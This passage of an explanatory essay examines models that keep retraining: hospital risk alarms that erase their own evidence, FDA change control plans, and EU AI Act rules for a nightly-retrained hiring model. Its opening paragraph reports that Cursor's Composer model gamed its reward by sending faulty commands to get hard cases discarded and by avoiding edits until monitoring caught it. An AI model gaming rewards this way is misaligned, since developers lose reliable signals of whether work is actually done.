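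Through the rapid updates, Composer also learned two ways to avoid a bad score. At first, the system discarded cases in which Composer sent a faulty command, so Composer could avoid losing points on a hard task by sending one. Cursor then began counting these cases as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The number of edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

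Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use than in a simulation, because real users notice when the work does not get done. This is plausible for code, which either runs or fails, but less reassuring for personal advice, because the people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it.

Neither of Cursor's accounts compares results for different groups of users, such as programmers who write their instructions in a less common language. Because a new version replaces the last one every five hours, there is little time to collect enough data on how each version performs for a small group.

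## Rules for systems that keep learning: US medical devices and the EU AI Act

Hospitals use models to predict which patients will soon get worse, so that staff can treat them in time. If treatment prevents the decline, a model that retrains on the hospital's records may learn to rate similar patients as low risk. US regulators let medical device makers agree on planned updates with them in advance. The European Union has written rules for systems that keep learning in many other fields, including hiring and lending.

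### Hospital models that erase their own evidence

Suppose that 1,000 intensive-care patients have the same warning signs, and that 200 of them would die without extra treatment. A model detects the signs and alerts staff, who prevent 150 of the deaths. The records now show a 5% death rate for these patients. If other patients die at the same rate, the signs no longer help to predict death, so the retrained model stops alerting staff. Among the next 1,000 patients with the signs, 200 die. After retraining on those deaths, the model starts alerting staff again. It can keep alternating in this way, like the bank that kept offering and withdrawing its payment plan.

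This is an outcome loop, as in lending, but here acting on the prediction prevents the outcome instead of making it more likely. The hospital records what happened to every patient, so selective labels are not the problem, but it does not know what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this process with data on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in two health systems. They varied how often staff acted on the predictions and how well the treatment worked, and tested three situations:

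- **Retraining.** A model that predicted deaths lost 9–39% of its specificity after retraining, according to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023). Specificity is the share of surviving patients for whom the model correctly raises no alarm.
- **One model after another.** A model that predicted deaths lost 8–15% if the researchers built it after the hospital had begun to use a model for acute kidney injury.
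- **Two models at once.** When the two models ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1–28%.

The last two are hidden feedback loops. The damage appears as false alarms because a model that no longer detects the warning signs has to flag more patients to catch the same share of deaths. If specificity falls from 80% to 60%, false alarms among 950 survivors double from 190 to 380.

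Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that preserved performance in every situation. Never updating a model is not safe either, because patients and treatments change.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, studied a different loop, in which the model's mistakes enter the records as facts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model finds them all but also flags 5% of the other 900. If staff record every flag as a diagnosis, the data contain 145 cases instead of 100. The next version learns to flag patients like all 145, and then wrongly flags 5% of the rest as well. By the tenth version, the share of patients without sepsis whom the model flags is

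1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

In simulations with real intensive-care data, Adam and colleagues found that false positives grew uncontrollably with the number of updates if clinicians accepted every prediction. Few clinicians would do so in practice, so the researchers also varied how much clinicians trusted the model over time. They propose discarding cases whose labels may be wrong, but this could also remove unusual cases with correct labels, which may be more common in groups with few patients.

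The published abstracts of both studies give results only for patients as a whole. But the first loop could affect groups unequally if staff respond to some patients' alarms more often than others'. Suppose the warning signs mean a 20% risk of death for everyone, and treatment prevents three-quarters of deaths. Staff act on 90% of alarms for group A and 30% for group B. The recorded death rates are then:

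- group A: 20% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.75) = 6.5%
- group B: 20% × (1 − 0.3 × 0.75) = 15.5%

If the retrained model can tell the groups apart, it will rate group A as much safer and may stop raising alarms for the patients the alarms had helped most. Davis and colleagues compared groups in their study of American veterans, but they applied models to past records, so the predictions did not affect anyone's treatment.

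In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected. A developer could then estimate risk from the patients whose alarms staff ignored. If staff ignored 100 of 1,000 alarms and 20 of those patients died, the estimated risk would be 20%. This would be correct if the 100 patients were typical of all 1,000, but staff probably ignore alarms mainly for patients who look well, which would make the estimate too low. Withholding alarms at random would avoid this problem, but few hospitals could justify this if they knew that the alarms saved lives.

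### Agreeing on updates before they happen

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before it makes a significant change. This would be impractical for a model that retrains every month. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for a set of future changes when it first applies to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain:

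1. a description of the planned changes
2. the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
3. an assessment of their effects

The maker of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it every three months on the latest two years of data, without changing its inputs or purpose. The plan could require each new version to find at least 85% of cases overall and in each listed patient group. If a version failed, the old one would stay in service. The plan could also require the maker to restore the previous version if false alarms after release exceeded a set limit. The maker would not need a new application for an update within the plan, but would need one to add a new purpose.

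Such a plan contains an update gate that a regulator has reviewed. The FDA recommends that makers assess the risk of unintended bias from each change and consider how the changes work together.

Whether the gate works still depends on the test cases. If they come from hospitals that already use the alarm, many patients with the warning signs will have survived because of it, so a version that no longer recognises those signs could pass. The maker could instead use cases from hospitals without the alarm, or from before it was introduced, although older cases become less relevant as treatments change.

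The FDA's summary of the guidance does not include how many devices have a plan or how many learn continuously. A maker may use a plan for a single update that engineers test by hand, so a device with a plan does not necessarily retrain unattended.

### The EU AI Act and a hiring model that retrains each night

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, targeted job advertising, credit scoring and some uses in policing and public benefits. Music recommendation is not on the list. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and some on the deployer, which uses it.

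Suppose a vendor sells employers a model that ranks job applicants. It receives 300 applications a day, 15 of them from members of an ethnic minority, and employers interview the 20 people it ranks highest. Each night, the model retrains on recruiters' latest decisions, and the new version replaces the old one if it is at least as accurate overall.

#### Feedback loops: Article 15(4)

Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. Providers must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The hiring model has such a loop, because recruiters judge only the people it ranks highly and their judgements train the next version. The vendor could weaken the loop by filling some interview places at random.

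It is hard to know how many random places would be enough. If the vendor fills 5% of places at random, it adds one random interview a day. One applicant in 20 comes from the minority, so it would take almost three years to hold 50 random interviews with minority applicants. At 0.5%, it would take 27 years. Both vendors have reduced the loop, but the article gives no figure for judging whether either has done enough. The settlement between Meta and the US government, by contrast, set numerical limits that an outside firm could check.

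In a student thesis, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) argues that ambiguous wording throughout the Act leaves its effectiveness uncertain. Deman also finds a gap in how the Act deals with emergent bias, which appears only once people use a system. The defence of open wording is that no single figure would suit both a hiring model and a medical alarm. A regulator can also compare a vendor's measures with what other companies have achieved.

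Technical standards could supply part of the missing test, and a provider that follows the official ones will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk rules partly because of delays in preparing these standards. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, also expects standards to help clarify the Act's provisions on fairness.

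A standard on bias would have to choose between measures that conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are qualified, and a model selects 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else. It treats qualified men and women equally but fails a test of equal selection rates, because it selects 40% of all the men and 24% of all the women. Meding warns of "fairness hacking", in which a developer picks whichever measure makes the system look fair. A vendor that retrains nightly could do this with each new version unless it had to choose the measure beforehand.

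Article 15(4) may also not cover some loops. It concerns outputs that may be biased, but the hospital model's first predictions were accurate, and the records became misleading because staff acted on those predictions. A vendor might also argue that a system updated in batches is a series of fixed models and so does not "continue to learn". The same argument could weaken the proposed Dutch ban on self-learning systems.

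#### Examining the data: Article 10

Article 10 requires providers to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. They must take suitable measures against the biases they find, and identify gaps in the data that prevent them from complying. For the hiring model, one gap is that nobody interviewed most of the low-ranked applicants.

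Article 10 also covers bias that arises without a feedback loop. For example, it would be relevant if the vendor added a feature that acted as a proxy for ethnicity.

The amended text applies the quality requirements "whenever such data sets are used". On a natural reading, the vendor must ensure that every night's data meet them, which would require automatic checks. But there are only 15 minority applicants a day. If the model recommends 30% of them on average, chance alone would typically shift the measured daily rate by about 12 percentage points.

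Pooling 60 days of applications would reduce this to about 1.5 points, but the result would mix the decisions of 60 different models. A better check would be to run each new version on the same stored set of several thousand applications before release. This would show immediately whether the new version recommends fewer people from a group than the old one did, but not whether the people it rejects would have done well.

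#### When an update counts as a new system: Articles 3(23) and 43(4)

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

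Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the American plan. The hiring vendor could specify that the model will retrain each night on the same kinds of data and that each group's recommendation rate on a fixed test set must stay within certain limits. Updates within those limits would not require a new assessment.

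Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, discusses a retailer that buys a screening system for entry-level jobs and then changes how it works or how the company uses it:

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Using it for promotions too, with staff records and a new video analysis feature | Probably, if the first assessment did not cover these changes |
| Using it for every job the company advertises | Unclear |
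| Retraining it periodically on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear, since accuracy may shift between groups |
| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off | Unclear, although the code and training data stay the same |
| Replacing the general-purpose AI model underneath | Depends on what the first assessment anticipated |

If the retailer rather than the vendor makes a substantial modification, the retailer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original vendor must then supply documentation, technical access and information about known failures, unless it had clearly said that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

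A provider can reduce the need for new assessments by describing future changes broadly in the first one. Providers of hiring systems also carry out the assessment themselves. Under the amended Act, outside assessment of Annex III systems currently concerns only biometric ones, such as facial recognition. An American device maker has to persuade the FDA to accept its plan, but a provider of a hiring system sets its own limits and decides whether they are adequate, although authorities can check this later.

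Small changes can also add up. Suppose the model recommends women at 95% of the rate for men, and the plan lets each update lower this figure by up to one percentage point. After 20 nightly updates, it could be 75%, even though every update followed the plan. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. A simpler safeguard would be to compare every version with the one the provider originally assessed, instead of with the previous night's version.

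Schnurr nevertheless thinks that routine updates should generally not count as substantial, because providers might otherwise avoid improving their systems. The paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies may benefit from such an approach, though the views are Schnurr's own. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

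#### Oversight and monitoring: Articles 14 and 72

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, disregard an output and stop the system. The article does not expressly require anyone to approve each new version.

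A recruiter who can reject the hiring model's suggestions provides some oversight, but cannot tell from one shortlist that the model is recommending fewer minority applicants than before. The officials who checked Dutch benefit applications had the same problem. Overseeing a model that retrains nightly would need someone who sees results by group and has the authority to restore an earlier version.

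Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. *Recital 155*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. Where relevant, the monitoring should cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. For a hiring model, this could include the platform that delivers the job ads, because who sees the ads affects who applies and therefore what the model learns.

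Schnurr gives a medical example of such an interaction. A hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second that uses this estimate to decide how readily to raise alarms afterwards. The provider of the first system retrains it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and its estimates become more accurate for older people. But the second system has never handled scores on the new scale and may raise alarms for the wrong patients. Patients may therefore be at greater risk even if neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

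The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The 2026 amendments made the template voluntary, so providers can adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. This may make it harder for regulators to compare how different vendors measure bias.

### When the rules apply

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start applying in August 2026. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main dates are now:

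| Systems | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Articles 43 and 72 concern only high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed the rules that define those systems. The two articles were not postponed themselves, but in practice they depend on the same dates as those rules.

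Systems already on the market before the relevant date are also exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly, although the 2030 deadline for public authorities still applies. If a vendor releases the hiring model in November 2027 and retrains it every night with the same features and method, the vendor could argue that the design has not changed. If that argument succeeded, the model could stay outside the high-risk rules even after its weights had changed completely. A regulator could reply that a large enough change in how the model treats applicants is a change of design, but the amendments do not settle the point.

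### Testing for bias with sensitive data

To compare ethnic groups, the vendor has to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law forbids companies from processing data on ethnicity, health, religion and other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies. Sex and age don't count as sensitive data under this rule, so the vendor can test for bias against women more easily than for bias against an ethnic minority.

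The AI Act originally contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems in Article 10(5). The 2026 amendments moved it to a new Article 4a, which is already in force, and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. They may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. The conditions include:

- other data, such as synthetic or anonymous data, would not be good enough
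- the company protects the data, for instance by replacing names with codes, and limits who can see them
- no other party receives or has access to the data
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first

These conditions limit the risk that someone will steal the data or use them to discriminate, but two of them are poorly suited to continuous retraining. Suppose the vendor finds that the model underrates minority applicants, corrects it and deletes the ethnicity data. If the bias returns a week later, the vendor can no longer measure it. The vendor might argue that it may keep the data until the storage period ends because a model that changes every night is never finally corrected, but a data protection authority could disagree.

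The ban on sharing is also awkward because the employer often holds the applicants' details while the vendor trains the model. The employer could run each version of the model on its own records and send the vendor only the recommendation rate for each group, such as 29% for minority applicants and 34% for others. The vendor would see the gap but could not use individual records to find its cause.

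Article 4a permits these tests but does not require companies outside the high-risk rules to run them. Legislators considered this testing especially important where outputs influence future inputs, so a company that retrains its model on its own decisions has a stronger case for using sensitive data than one whose model stays fixed.

### Proving discrimination by a model that no longer exists

The AI Act regulates how companies build and monitor systems. A rejected applicant's claim of unlawful discrimination falls mainly under separate EU and national laws, which already apply. Deman concludes that the Act can reduce bias but is poorly suited to deciding questions of discrimination.

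EU law distinguishes two main kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected trait. Meding points out that it does not require intent. If retraining led the hiring model to take points off applicants for being women, the employer could be liable even if nobody had wanted or noticed this.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. It resembles disparate impact in American law. An employer can justify the rule if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For example, if the model took points off for career breaks, it would disadvantage many mothers, and the employer would have to show why the breaks mattered for the job.

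A comparison of one trait at a time may miss discrimination against a combination of traits. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups:

| Applicants | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Women recommended | 70 | 30 |
| Men recommended | 30 | 70 |

The model recommends half of women, half of men, half of younger people and half of older people, but only 30% of older women. Meding notes that it is still unclear whether the EU's Court of Justice recognises such intersectional discrimination as a separate category.

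#### Why nightly retraining makes proof harder

Under EU equality law, someone who establishes facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the burden could shift when an employer's pay system was opaque and women in a fairly large group of employees earned less on average than men. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a refusal to give any information could count against the employer.

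Suppose a woman applies for a job in March and complains in June, after the hiring model has changed about 90 times. To test for direct discrimination, an expert would run the March version on her application twice, changing only her recorded sex. To test for indirect discrimination, the expert would run the same version on many applications and compare the results for women and men. Testing the June version cannot show whether either kind of discrimination occurred in March, because retraining may have removed the bias or created a different one.

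Records of past decisions are a partial substitute, but combining records from several versions of a model can hide differences between them. Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply every night. For the first 30 nights the model recommends 20% of women and 40% of men, and for the next 30 it recommends 36% of women and 28% of men. Over all 60 nights it recommends 28% of women and 34% of men, so the women's rate is 82% of the men's, but in the first 30 nights it was only 50%. A woman rejected in those first 30 nights would have a much stronger case than the combined figures suggest.

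The employer also faces a difficulty if the burden of proof shifts, because it must then show that the March version did not discriminate, and good results from the current version will not show this. Keeping old versions therefore protects employers whose models were fair as well as applicants who were treated unfairly.

Under the AI Act, high-risk systems will have to log events automatically, and providers and deployers will generally have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Providers will also have to keep the technical documentation for ten years. These rules do not expressly require the vendor to keep a working copy of every night's model. A log showing that an applicant received a score of 0.42 is not enough to work out what her score would have been if she were a man.

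The amended Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain documentation through the authority that supervises the AI system. Article 86 will give many people affected by a high-risk system the right to an explanation of its role in a decision. Both rights depend on companies keeping adequate records, which the Dutch benefits office failed to do.

Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle to archiving every version of a hiring model. If each version is 50 megabytes, a year of nightly versions takes up about 18 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. The vendor would also need to record which version scored each application, the cut-off in use and the results of the update gate. Data protection law makes it harder to keep the applications themselves, but an expert could test an archived model without them, by running it on invented applications that differ only in sex or in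 a suspected proxy for it, such as a career break.
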